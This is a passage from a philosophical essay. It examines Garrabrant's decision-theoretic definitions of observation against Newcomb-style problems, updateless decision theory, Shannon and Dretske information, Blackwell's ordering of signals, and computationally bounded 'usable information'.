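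The dependence of observation on description is harder to accept when the description is extremely fine. Suppose each world includes a record of which option the agent took. To observe the rain, a woman would need an option that leaves the record of one option when it rains and of another when it is dry. Every option leaves the same record whatever the weather, so she has no such option, even if she can see the rain clearly. At this level of description, no agent with more than one option observes anything that could turn out either way. Garrabrant acknowledges that something inside an agent differs between following a conditional policy and following a constant one. A complete physical description of the woman would include her thoughts as she picks up the umbrella, so it would probably come close to this extreme.

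A description can also be too coarse. Put the woman back behind closed shutters and let the worlds record only the weather and whether she gets wet. If it is dry outside, she stays dry whatever she does. Her two options are then:

| | Rain | Dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | rain, stays dry | no rain, stays dry |
| Leave it | rain, gets wet | no rain, stays dry |

She now passes the test for observing rain without looking outside, checking a forecast or asking anyone. She can match the policy of taking the umbrella only when it rains by always taking it, because the description leaves out the needless carrying. She can match the opposite policy, taking it only when it is dry, by always leaving it at home.

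A defender of the account needs a way to choose the right level between these extremes. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, later made the level part of the definition, so that an agent observes an event *with respect to* a world model. He suggested thinking of this model as containing everything the agent cares about. This avoids the overly fine description, since few people care exactly which thoughts they have as they pick up an umbrella, but it doesn't avoid the coarse one. If the woman cares only about getting wet, the table above contains everything that matters to her, and she still counts as observing rain when the shutters are closed.

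That verdict is partly right, because she can plan as though it will rain and lose nothing, so a window would be useless to her. Garrabrant explains the later definition as saying that the agent can "safely assume" the event holds, which is true of her. But she could assume rain just as safely on a cloudless day, so safely assuming that it is raining is different from observing that it is. The earlier proposal would exclude this case, because it counts an event as observed only if the agent's choices make a difference both inside and outside it. The dependence on description is therefore correct as a result about the effort and value of looking, but it is a flaw in an account of what people ordinarily mean by observing, which does not depend on how much else they care about.

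### Whether the two are one

An agent that fails to observe something in the full frame can observe it if we move to a later time or drop some detail. Garrabrant found the two changes so similar that he wondered whether a single definition could cover both. Ramana Kumar replied by arguing against this, using the hot machine as an example.

Kumar rewrote the coarse frame to use the same worlds as the fine one by changing every C to an H, as though the machine always ran hot, instead of deleting the third letter. Primality is observable in this heated frame, just as it is when the heat is left out. He then asked whether externalizing some part of the program's choice could turn the original frame into the heated one. It cannot, because externalizing changes who decides but not which worlds can occur. All eight worlds occur in the original frame and only four in the heated one.

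The argument is short and sound, but Kumar offered it only as suggestive, and it leaves room for a looser connection. Suppose we externalize the heat, so that the environment determines whether the machine runs hot, and the program has a plan for each case. The program has four possible plans for when the machine is hot and two for when it is cool, which makes eight combined plans. It now observes which of three things is true: the machine is hot and the number is prime, the machine is hot and the number is not prime, or the machine is cool. It still does not observe primality itself, because it can only guess when the machine is cool. The yes-or-no test could not give this conditional answer earlier, and we reach it by moving to a later time without dropping any detail.

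Garrabrant's next theory, finite factored sets, also links time and detail. In an interview with Filan (2021), *9 - Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he explained that in this theory a coarser description of a situation is never later than a finer description of the same situation. The three-digit game already has this pattern, since the history up to the first digit is a coarser description of the finished number than the history up to the second.

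Garrabrant wrote in 2021 that factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time, whereas Cartesian frames "mostly" fail to. He did not explain the failure there, but one weakness is that the modeller supplies the times in the definition of "observable after time *T*", although he had hoped to derive time from an agent's choices. Any sequence of finer and finer partitions will work. For example, we could read Yosef and Zoe's number from right to left, first the last digit, then the last two, then all three. The theorem also holds for this backwards order, with observables never shrinking and controllables never growing, so we can't use it to determine which order is the real one.

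The frame still retains some information about the real order. Externalizing Yosef's first digit makes Zoe's digit observable, but externalizing his third digit does not, because Zoe may still be responding to the first. Garrabrant had sketched a way to use such differences. He would list which quantities some part of a given agent could choose while observing which others, and then look at how much it could observe for each amount it chose. Yosef could choose the third digit while observing the first two, or choose both of his digits while observing nothing. Garrabrant thought the boundary of what is possible looked a lot like time, but he did not develop the idea.

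## When the choice affects what is observed

In the three-digit game, Zoe responds to a digit that Yosef has already written. Decision theorists also study predictors, who respond to a choice before it is made. When a predictor is involved, a person can look at something and still fail to observe it by Garrabrant's definition.

### The transparent boxes

A woman faces two transparent boxes. The small one holds $1,000, and the large one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the large one. Before she arrived, a predictor predicted what she would do if she saw that the large box was full. If he expected her to leave the small box behind, he put $1,000,000 in the large one. Otherwise, he left it empty. She knows all this, and she can see that the large box is full.

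This is transparent Newcomb, which Garrabrant credits to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). In the older Newcomb's problem, the large box is closed and she has only two policies. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that she now has four, because she can respond to what is in the box. The table below applies the 2020 frame definition to these policies, and its last column gives the average amount she would take home.

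| Policy | Predictor right | Predictor wrong | Average if he is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box only, whatever she sees | full, $1,000,000 | empty, $0 | $990,000 |
| Large box only if it is full, both if it is empty | full, $1,000,000 | empty, $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Both if the large box is full, large box only if it is empty | empty, $0 | full, $1,001,000 | $10,010 |
| Both, whatever she sees | empty, $1,000 | full, $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

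Suppose the predictor is never wrong, so "predictor right" is the frame's only column. This column contains both worlds with a full box and worlds with an empty one, so by the column lemma she does not observe whether the box is full. To observe this, she would need an option that copied "both, whatever she sees" if the box was full and "large box only, whatever she sees" if it was empty. But always taking both leads to an empty box, and always taking only the large one leads to a full box. No such option can exist, because it would have to make the box empty if it was full and full if it was empty.

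By the same definition, she *controls* whether the box is full, since two of her policies guarantee a full box and the other two guarantee an empty one. If the predictor is sometimes wrong, the frame has both columns and no policy guarantees either result, so she loses this control. She still doesn't observe the contents, because each column contains both full and empty boxes.

*Coherent Care*, a recent essay defending the updateless approach, mentions other rules the predictor might follow, such as considering what she would do if she saw that the large box was empty. The lemma applies to any rule that makes the contents depend on her policy.

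A single mixed column prevents observation, however unlikely that column is. Suppose a predictor fills the box on one day in a million, and on every other day somebody decides at random whether to fill it. Frames contain no probabilities, so the predictor's column counts as much as the others, and the agent never observes what is in the box. Taken strictly, the definition implies that an agent who must include a predictor among her possible environments observes nothing that the predictor might have arranged in response to her policy.

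### The coin and the $100

Vladimir Nesov published the other problem, counterfactual mugging, on LessWrong in March 2009. A predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the woman for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin lands tails, so he shows it to her, explains the arrangement and asks for the money.

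Her frame has two options:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | receives $10,000 | loses $100 |
| Refuse if asked | receives nothing | loses nothing |

The column lemma does not rule out observation here, since one column contains only heads and the other only tails. She has no influence on the coin. But to observe how it landed, she would need an option with the same outcome as "pay" after heads and "refuse" after tails, so that she collected the $10,000 and kept the $100, and she has no such option. Her table has the same structure as the one for the closed shutters, even though she is looking at the coin.

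As with the hot machine, the result depends on what the worlds include. Suppose she can also whistle or stay silent after seeing the coin, and the predictor ignores this. If the worlds include only the coin and the whistling, she can choose whether to whistle on heads and, separately, whether to whistle on tails, so she observes the coin. If the worlds also include the money, she no longer observes the coin.

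Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

on average, while being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After tails, paying simply costs her $100. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question of where the halves come from once she knows how the coin landed. An updateful agent has replaced them with 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and refuses. An updateless agent may be just as sure that the coin landed tails, but she still uses the halves to compare policies, and pays.

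Paying after tails is harder to defend than leaving the small box behind, because the woman who pays ends up with less money than she brought, while the woman who leaves the box gets a million dollars. The wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* calls cases like the small box "all-upside", because updateless choice gives a better result in the situation the agent is actually in. It calls cases like paying after tails "mixed-upside", because the benefit goes to other possible selves.

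### Observing in a finite factored set

Garrabrant's 2021 definition of observing has two conditions, and each of these problems violates a different one. The definition uses finite factored sets, which are finite sets of possibilities with factors chosen so that picking one value for each factor always singles out exactly one possibility. Filan illustrated the idea with the points of a plane, using the horizontal and vertical coordinates as factors, although a plane has infinitely many points.

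For the woman at the open window, we can use three factors: the weather, what she would do if it rained, and what she would do if it was dry. Each has two values, so there are eight possible worlds. If we record only the weather and what she does with the umbrella, we get a coarser description with four worlds, because we leave out what she would have done in the other weather.

The *history* of a quantity is the smallest set of factors that is enough to work out its value. Two quantities are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. We can also ask whether they are orthogonal within some of the possibilities, such as the dry ones, by working out both histories there. (The full definition has a further requirement for cases where restricting the possibilities ties factors together.)

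Let *A* be the agent's choice, *E* an event and *W* a description of everything the agent cares about. Then *A* observes *E* with respect to *W* if

1. *A* is orthogonal to whether *E* holds, and
2. *A* is orthogonal to *W* within the possibilities where *E* does not hold.

In other words, the choice doesn't affect whether the event holds, and if the event doesn't hold, the choice doesn't affect anything the agent cares about.

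At the open window, the woman's plan for rain meets both conditions for observing rain, because it affects neither the weather nor what happens on a dry day. Under Garrabrant's definition, an agent observes a whole quantity if its choice is orthogonal to the quantity and can be divided into parts that each observe one value. The team in his multiplicative definitions is divided in the same way. When the shutters are closed, the woman makes a single choice for both kinds of weather. That choice affects what she carries on dry days, so it violates condition 2 for rain.

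In transparent Newcomb, what she would do on seeing a full box helps determine whether the box is full, which violates condition 1. In counterfactual mugging, the coin is a factor of its own, so condition 1 holds. But if the coin lands heads, her choice determines whether she receives $10,000, which violates condition 2 for observing tails. Garrabrant also diagnoses both problems this way.

### When it is safe to assume what you see

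The two conditions explain why such an agent can safely assume *E*, whether or not *E* holds. Write the expected value of an option *a* as

P(*E* | *a*) · *V*(*E*, *a*) + P(not *E* | *a*) · *V*(not *E*, *a*),

where *V*(*E*, *a*) is the average value of taking *a* if *E* holds. By condition 1, the two probabilities are the same for every option. By condition 2, so is *V*(not *E*, *a*). The options can then differ only in *V*(*E*, *a*), so as long as *E* has some chance of holding, an agent that assumes *E* ranks them just as an agent that considers every possibility does.

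In counterfactual mugging, a woman who assumes the coin landed tails refuses to pay and saves $100, but this policy means she receives nothing instead of $10,000 when the coin lands heads. In Newcomb's problem, a woman who assumes the large box is full takes both boxes, and gains an extra $1,000 if it is. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, this policy lowers the chance that the box is full from 99% to 1%.

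Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, arrive at nearly the same conditions while studying updateless agents. Such an agent acts as though it had updated on an observation if its choice has a negligible effect on how likely each observation is and on how well things go after the other observations. This is looser than Garrabrant's definition because it allows negligible effects. It would let the woman ignore a predictor who turns up one day in a million, unless the stakes on that day were enormous. Garrabrant also allows for approximation, suggesting that someone who sees that a coin came up heads might assume her decision makes no difference in the worlds where it came up tails, even though this may be only roughly true.

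A variation by Demski and colleagues shows how much depends on the predictor. The predictor now uses a coin of unknown bias and lets the woman watch some practice tosses. He then tosses it for real, asking for $10 if it lands one way and offering $100 if it lands the other.

If he rewards her according to what she would do after the particular practice tosses she saw, an updateless agent uses those tosses to estimate the bias. She pays unless the chance of the losing side is above 10/11, the point at which losing $10 and gaining $100 balance out. If he instead rewards her with a probability equal to her chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses she might have seen, she ignores the practice tosses and pays as though the coin were fair, because every bias was equally likely at the start.

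The frame definition accounts for this difference. When the predictor considers only the practice tosses she saw, her plan for one series of tosses does not affect her reward after any other series. She can therefore combine her plans for different series freely, so she observes the practice tosses, though not the toss that counts. When he averages over the possible series, her plan for each one affects her reward after all the others, so she does not observe the practice tosses either.

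### The case for not updating

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in 2009. In the version he proposed in 2010, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected value according to its starting probabilities, then follows it whatever it sees. An updateless theorist can accept Garrabrant's verdicts on the box and the coin and use them to explain why the agent should not update. Updating would make the agent ignore the heads worlds, even though its choice still affects what happens in them.

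Demski and colleagues argue from stability. Before the toss, a woman who would refuse to pay after tails has good reason to bind herself to paying. An updateful agent that could rewrite its own program would thus want to change how it decides, whereas an updateless one would already pay. They prove that an agent using Dai's later version never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided that results depend only on what the agent does in each situation and not on how it reaches its decisions. Under that assumption, any policy that includes self-modification can be matched by one without it that has the same outward behaviour and so the same value. They find this result too easy, because an agent that settles its whole policy in one step never has to trust its later decisions.

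One way to reconcile the two sides is to say that they are answering different questions. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Similarly, taking both boxes might be the best act even if the best policy is to leave the small one.

*Coherent Care* rejects this compromise. It argues that a decision problem has to include how the agent gets into the situation, so that we can compare how different ways of deciding do in it. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that takes both boxes will rarely find the large one full. That is the main effect of being such an agent, and we leave it out if we ask only what to do in front of a full box. The updateless agent gets the best average results across the whole problem in both transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging.

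The essay also acknowledges that an updateless agent needs starting probabilities, while an updateful one needs only its present beliefs, and that it is unclear what those probabilities should be for a real agent. It also suggests that an agent might reasonably refuse the $100 if it cares only about the world it is actually in. Garrabrant's definition allows for such an agent. If the woman doesn't care what would have happened after heads, *W* leaves it out and her choice meets condition 2, so she observes tails.

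The essay also considers another way to describe the boxes. To make his prediction, the predictor may have to imagine the woman in front of a full box, and this imagined woman sees money that may not exist. If both women know only that the box *appears* full, each has to allow that she may be the imagined one, whose choice determines whether the real box gets the million. Each could then leave the small box behind by ordinary updating. On this description, the woman observes an appearance and draws a cautious conclusion from it. This avoids saying that she fails to observe what is in front of her, but it requires treating an imagined woman as somebody who might be her.

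### "You can see it"

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless theory. An agent who follows it should consider what would happen if the theory recommended each available act. The agent then leaves the small box behind, because the predictor would have foreseen any other recommendation. Schwarz objects that the agent knows there is a million in the large box: "You can see it." What the box would have contained under a different recommendation seems irrelevant to him.

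Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once. A follower of functional decision theory refuses, because blackmailers seldom bother people who would refuse. But this person is already being blackmailed, so she can no longer choose to avoid blackmail. Schwarz calls the recommendation to refuse insane, though he concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

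Defenders often reply that their agents end up richer. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom we compare. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more, and the same is true among people who see an empty one. Agents who take only one box do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent faces a full box. He accepts that this is a sensible measure for an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. But the engineer would have to consider every environment, including one in which somebody punishes agents for following functional decision theory. The assumption that Demski and colleagues use in their proof excludes such punishment. Schwarz would rather build an agent that cares about others, or is too proud to give in to blackmail, and let it decide in the ordinary way.

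MacAskill's "Bomb" is a harder case for the updateless side. In the version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. A predictor, now long dead, put a live bomb in the left-hand box if he expected her to take the right-hand one on seeing a bomb, and otherwise left it empty. He is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She sees a bomb. Under functional decision theory, she should take the left-hand box and burn to death, because a policy of taking it would almost certainly have left the box empty and spared her the cleaning. Under Garrabrant's frame definition, she does not observe the bomb.

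*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating LessWrong-style decision theories as theories of commitment instead of decision. Most people would agree that it is worth accepting, in advance, a one in a trillion trillion chance of death to avoid some tedious cleaning, just as they accept tiny risks every day. The remaining question is whether a person should act as she would earlier have bound herself to act. The essay identifies Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which holds that she should, as the closest academic view.

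Schwarz and MacAskill were writing about what to choose, but their objection also applies to a definition of observing. If the definition implies that a woman can stare at a bomb without observing it, it seems to define something other than observing. It fails here as an account of what people ordinarily mean, because the woman perceives the bomb. She also receives information about it in Dretske's sense, since the light that reaches her depends lawfully on what is in the box.

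She can even make her decisions depend on whether the large box is full. The best of the four policies for the transparent boxes, worth $990,010, is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, and she can follow it only because she can see inside. Under Garrabrant's 2018 definition, which compares actions, she knows whether the box is full because she has all four policies, and the woman in counterfactual mugging likewise knows how the coin landed. Under the frame definition, neither woman knows, because options have to match in their whole results, including what the predictor does.

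None of this settles whether to update. Someone can agree that the woman sees the coin and knows it landed tails, yet still think she should pay because of what her policy earns after heads. Someone else can adopt Garrabrant's use of "observe" and think she should refuse, since heads did not happen. The definition identifies a large class of cases in which the two sides agree. Outside that class, saying that she "does not observe" the coin only restates the updateless theorist's reason for paying.

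### Observations that no policy planned for

An updateless agent decides in advance how it will respond to everything it might see. A researcher who writes as Diffractor has pointed out that choosing such a policy already involves something like observing. The agent has to estimate, for example, how likely rain is or how much its choice in one situation affects what happens in another. If these estimates had been different, it would have chosen a different policy, but none of its policies specifies how to respond to the estimates.

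Diffractor calls an observation *plannable* if the agent could decide beforehand how to react to it, and *unplanned* if the agent could not or did not. Adding the estimates to the table of possible observations would still leave some estimates unplanned, because the agent would need new estimates to work out the best way to fill in the larger table. The table would also become far larger than the 2ⁿ entries already needed for *n* yes-or-no signals.

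In Diffractor's own theory, an agent's earlier beliefs only partly determine its choice. The agent judges a choice's effects on its own future by its current beliefs, and the effects on alternative courses of events by the beliefs it held at the last moment before it knew which course events would take. After tails, for example, the woman would judge the loss of $100 by what she believes now and the $10,000 by what she believed just before the toss. If she discovers that the $100 would save a life, this can outweigh the earlier considerations, even if she never planned for it.

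Frames have particular trouble with what an agent learns purely by thinking. Suppose a woman has to bet on whether 8,051 is prime and has not yet tried dividing it. The number is 83 × 97, so it is not prime in any possible world, and the event "8,051 is prime" is empty. Every agent observes the empty event, so she counts as observing that the number is not prime before she has done any arithmetic. We could add an impossible world in which 8,051 is prime, but we would then have to decide what else is true there, and by the usual rules of mathematics, anything follows from a false mathematical statement. Schwarz raises this difficulty for functional decision theory, whose followers have to imagine a mathematical function giving an output that it does not give. Garrabrant listed extending frames to this kind of uncertainty as a major open problem.

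He was also interested in an agent that sees a proof of what it is about to do. Suppose somebody may show the woman a proof that she will take her umbrella, and that all such proofs are correct. Somebody can show her one if her policy is to take the umbrella on seeing it, but not if her policy is to leave the umbrella at home. Her policy therefore helps determine whether she sees the proof, just as it helps determine whether the large box is full, so by the column lemma she does not observe the proof.

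Garrabrant thinks her decision about how to respond to such a proof comes logically before the proof, regardless of their order in time, so the full proof is not a true input to the decision. He told Filan that an agent examining a prediction of itself can hold only a less detailed version of its own reasoning, because the examination is part of that reasoning. In factored sets, a coarser description can come before a finer one, and Garrabrant hopes to use this to resolve the apparent circularity of a decision that depends on its own effects. The agent's rough model of the effects would come first, then the decision, and then the effects in full detail.

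Nobody has yet turned these ideas into an updateless theory for agents that learn by reasoning. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, Garrabrant and others' method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. They propose treating the complete list of the agent's probabilities as its observation. But a sentence stating all these probabilities is longer than any sentence the agent has so far assigned a probability, so the agent has no estimate of how likely it was to end up with those beliefs. Sam Eisenstat has devised a way around this problem.

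Such an agent also faces a problem about when to fix its policy. Before it has thought much, it may believe almost anything about mathematics, and it would be unwise to fix its policy permanently based on those beliefs. But if it waits until it has thought more, it has already updated on some of the results. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* refers to a 2023 draft by Martín Soto on why being fully updateless about logic appears to be impossible.

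## Noisy signals and the value of information

Most evidence about the weather is imperfect but better than none. Suppose the woman keeps her shutters closed but has a roof sensor connected to a kitchen display, which reads either "rain" or "dry" and is sometimes wrong. On the informational account, the display informs her about the rain to the extent that it reduces her uncertainty, so she learns more from a better sensor, whereas Garrabrant's test gives only a yes or no answer to whether she observes the rain.

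### Measuring information

Information theorists measure uncertainty by entropy. If a quantity *Y* takes the value *y* with probability *p*(*y*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*).

When rain and dry weather are equally likely, the entropy is one bit. When one of them has probability 0.9, it is 0.47 bits, and when the weather is certain, it is zero. The mutual information between a signal *X* and *Y* is the amount by which learning *X* reduces this entropy on average:

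*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

Suppose it rains on half of all mornings and the sensor is right 90% of the time, whatever the weather. Either reading leaves her 90% sure of the weather, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the sensor carries 0.53 bits of information about the weather. A sensor that is right 55% of the time carries about 0.007 bits, and one that is right half the time carries none. One that is always wrong carries a full bit, because she can reverse its readings.

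Dretske's condition, which requires the signal to make a fact certain, is much stricter. Under it, a "rain" reading from the 90% sensor never carries the information *that it is raining*, however many bits the sensor carries about the weather. Dretske had a good reason to reject a lower threshold such as 0.9. Suppose a second sensor detects wind, is also right 90% of the time, and errs independently of the first. Both are right only 81% of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, the woman could have the information that it is raining and the information that it is windy without having the information that it is both. Copying causes a similar problem. If the cable to the kitchen reverses one reading in ten, the display is right 82% of the time, and every further cable of this kind brings it closer to 50%. Dretske wanted information to survive being passed along a chain, and any threshold below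 1 prevents this. However, hardly any real instrument meets his condition unless we ignore remote possibilities, such as a stuck needle.

Dretske's condition is closer to Garrabrant's than to Shannon's measure, since both conditions concern what is possible and not how likely it is. But Dretske's applies to one reading at a time. Suppose a rain alarm never rings on dry mornings and rings on only half of the rainy ones. When the alarm rings, it carries the information that it is raining. The woman still doesn't observe the rain by Garrabrant's definition, because his test covers every possible morning, and when the alarm is silent it could be either raining or dry.

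### The sensor in a Cartesian frame

If the worlds record only the umbrella and the weather, the sensor gives her this frame:

| | Rain, reads "rain" | Rain, reads "dry" | Dry, reads "rain" | Dry, reads "dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it | UR | UR | UD | UD |
| Leave it | NR | NR | ND | ND |
| Take it only if the display reads "rain" | UR | NR | UD | ND |
| Take it only if the display reads "dry" | NR | UR | ND | UD |

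To observe the rain, she would need an option that matches "take it" in the two rainy columns and "leave it" in the two dry ones. That option would be the row UR, UR, ND, ND, which she does not have. She cannot observe the reading either, because these worlds do not specify it.

Suppose each world also includes the reading, so that there are now eight worlds. She can take any two of her options and follow one or the other depending on the reading, so she observes the reading but not the rain, as with the barometer that might be faulty.

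The table is the same whether the sensor is right 90%, 55% or 50% of the time, or wrong only once in a billion mornings, because frames contain no probabilities. Only a perfect sensor removes the two middle columns, which makes the table identical to the one for the open shutters. But a view through a window can also be misleading, so a modeller who includes every possible error will conclude that nobody ever observes the weather. To avoid this conclusion, the modeller has to leave out some possibilities, as Dretske does, or find a way to measure how close someone comes to observing.

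### What a signal is worth

Suppose that carrying the umbrella causes the woman 4 units of annoyance and getting wet causes her 10. Without a sensor, she should always take the umbrella, since leaving it causes 5 units on average. In general, she should take it whenever the probability of rain is above 0.4.

With a perfect sensor, she carries it only on the rainy half of mornings, at an average cost of 2. With the 90% sensor, she takes it on the half of mornings when the display reads "rain", which costs 4 each time. On the other half she leaves it and gets wet one time in ten, which costs 1 on average. The total is

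½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5.

The value of a signal is the amount it saves her when she makes the best use of it, so the 90% sensor is worth 1.5 and the perfect sensor is worth 2. The 55% sensor is worth nothing because even a "dry" reading leaves a 0.45 chance of rain, which is above 0.4, so she takes the umbrella whatever the sensor reads.

| Sensor is right | Information about rain | Average cost | Value |
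|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 bits | 4 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.007 bits | 4 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 1 bit | 2 | 2 |

The 55% sensor is informative, and her choices can depend on it, since nothing prevents her from doing what it indicates. But if she is sensible, they would not. Whether a signal is informative, whether her choices can depend on it, and whether they would if she were sensible are separate questions. For example, she can let a coin decide whether she takes the umbrella, though the coin carries no information about rain. And if carrying the umbrella were no burden at all, she would always take it, so even a perfect sensor would be worthless to her.

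On Garrabrant's account, an agent can observe something even when the signal is worthless to her. With the perfect sensor and the weightless umbrella, she observes the rain but has no use for the information.

Mutual information equals the value of a signal for one particular decision. Suppose the woman has to announce a probability of rain each morning, and her penalty is −log₂ of the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. Without a sensor she should announce 0.5, for a penalty of one bit. With the 90% sensor she should announce 0.9 or 0.1, which lowers her average penalty by 0.53 bits, to 0.47. Her penalty is 0.85 bits lower when the sensor is right and 2.32 bits higher when it is wrong. Even the 55% sensor helps, because her best announcement moves from 0.5 to 0.55 or 0.45. In the umbrella decision she has only two options, so a small change in her beliefs often doesn't change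 what she should do.

### Comparing signals for every decision

The statistician David Blackwell asked when one signal is at least as good as another for everybody, whatever they have to decide. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives his answer, from papers of 1951 and 1953, as the equivalence of three conditions. For two signals *σ* and *σ′* about the same quantity, they are:

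- **Garbling:** *σ′* is a noisy version of *σ*, so that somebody who had only *σ* could imitate *σ′* by adding random errors.
- **Feasibility:** every strategy that is possible with *σ′* is also possible with *σ*.
- **Preference:** no decision-maker, whatever her prior beliefs and her losses, expects to do better with *σ′* than with *σ*.

It is easy to see why a garbled signal is never better. If the woman with the 90% sensor reverses its reading with probability 7/16, the result is right

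0.9 × 9/16 + 0.1 × 7/16 = 0.55

of the time. She can therefore imitate the 55% sensor and do whatever its owner does.

The converse is easiest to see in a graph. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) contains one for a doctor who relies on whether a patient has a cough. A similar graph for the umbrella plots the probability that the woman takes it when it rains against the probability that she takes it when it is dry. With the shutters closed, she can reach only the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. With the 90% sensor, she can reach a diamond with corners at (0, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (1, 1) and (0.1, 0.9). The 55% sensor gives a much thinner diamond inside that one, and a perfect sensor gives the whole square.

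Suppose *σ′* allows some point that *σ* does not. The region for *σ* is convex, because she can toss a coin to mix any two of her strategies, so a straight line separates the new point from the region. We can use the slope of that line to choose payoffs for taking the umbrella in the rain and on dry days so that the new point earns more than any point in the region. *σ′* is then better in the decision problem with those payoffs. So if *σ′* is never better, *σ* must allow everything that *σ′* allows, including the strategy "do what *σ′* indicates". To carry out that strategy with *σ* alone, she has to turn each reading of *σ* into an action, perhaps at random, so that the actions occur as often in each kind of weather as the readings of *σ′* would, which makes *σ′* a garbling of *σ*. Signals with more readings require problems with more actions and a picture with more dimensions. *Information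 and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this finite case with the same idea, using a separating hyperplane in place of the line.

The garbling condition is stated only in terms of information, and the feasibility condition only in terms of what the agent can do, yet they rank signals in exactly the same way. This is the best reason to think that the informational and decision-theoretic accounts describe the same thing. The earlier correspondence between partitions and sets of policies is the special case without noise, where garbling a signal just merges some parts of its partition. Blackwell's theorem extends the correspondence to signals that are sometimes wrong. Frames handle such signals badly.

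The theorem holds only if the signal is free, the agent's policy affects neither the weather nor the reading, and the agent can carry out any rule that turns readings into actions. The second condition rules out the predictors of the previous section.

Even when these conditions hold, many pairs of signals have no ranking, because each signal is more useful than the other for some decisions. The 90% sensor and the rain alarm are an example. With her ordinary umbrella, the woman does better with the sensor. The alarm is worth only 0.5 to her: she takes the umbrella when it rings and leaves it at home when it is silent, since the chance of rain is then one in three. But suppose her only umbrella is so awkward that carrying it costs 9.2. She should then take it only if the probability of rain is above 0.92. The sensor never raises the probability that high, so it is worthless to her. The alarm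 makes her certain of rain on a quarter of mornings and saves her 0.8 each time, so it is worth 0.2. As *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out, if two decision problems rank a pair of signals in opposite ways, neither signal is a garbling of the other.

Mutual information ranks the sensor above the alarm, because the sensor carries 0.53 bits and the alarm carries 0.31. But the owner of the awkward umbrella does better with the alarm. If observing more means having more choices that can depend on the weather, then two people often can't be ranked by how well they observe it.

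### Information that arrives but cannot be used

Suppose a friend who has seen the street sends the woman a long letter describing the morning. He encrypts it with RSA, a scheme in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but decrypting is practical only with a private one. She has the published key, a pencil and half an hour. The letter is too long and varied for her to work out by encrypting guesses and comparing them with what she received.

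The encrypted text determines the letter, which determines the weather. The text therefore carries the full bit about the rain by Shannon's measure, and it meets Dretske's condition for carrying the information that it is raining. In Blackwell's ordering it is equivalent to the letter, because each is a noiseless garbling of the other. Yet it is no use to her, because she can make her choice about the umbrella depend on whether the first digit is odd, but not on whether the letter reports rain.

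Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the informational account to deal with such cases. They start with a family *V* of rules that an observer can use to turn a signal into a forecast. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in *V* achieves in the forecasting game above. The usable information is the amount by which the signal lowers that penalty:

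*I_V*(*X* → *Y*) = *H_V*(*Y*) − *H_V*(*Y* | *X*).

If *V* contains every possible rule, this equals mutual information. If *V* contains only rules the woman can apply before she leaves, the encrypted text has almost no usable information about the rain. Decrypting the text raises the amount to one bit.

A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that processing a signal cannot increase its mutual information with something else. Processing can increase usable information, which seems right for observers with limited time. The program in the hot machine example gains no information in Shannon's sense by testing whether its number is prime, since the number already determines the answer. But it needs to do the calculation before it can act on the answer.

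Usable information can also be asymmetric. Encrypting a letter is easy but decrypting it is hard, so the letter can provide a lot of usable information about the encrypted text and almost none in the other direction. Mutual information is symmetric, which makes it an odd measure of a one-way relation like the woman's observation of the rain.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also criticizes Shannon's theory for assuming observers with unlimited computing power. It proposes measuring the structure that a limited observer can learn from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator. Xu and colleagues' measure fits the question about observation more closely because it concerns a signal and one particular quantity, rather than what someone can learn from a body of data in general.

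Without any change, the decision-theoretic account correctly implies that the woman doesn't observe the rain, because she couldn't carry out the policy "take it only if the letter reports rain". But, as with the 300-digit number, it also implies that there is at least one digit of the encrypted text that she doesn't observe, though she can read them all.

Xu and colleagues' repair brings the informational account closer to its rival. They describe *V* as the set of models the agent is allowed to use, which makes it a set of options. They also require that any forecast the agent can make, she can make regardless of the signal, so she can ignore her evidence. This is the same requirement of constant policies that excluded the stone and the pine cone earlier. And the modeller has to decide what belongs in *V*, just as Garrabrant's modeller has to decide what the agent could do. To say how useful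 information is to a particular person, we seem to need a list of what that person can do with it.

### Degrees of observability

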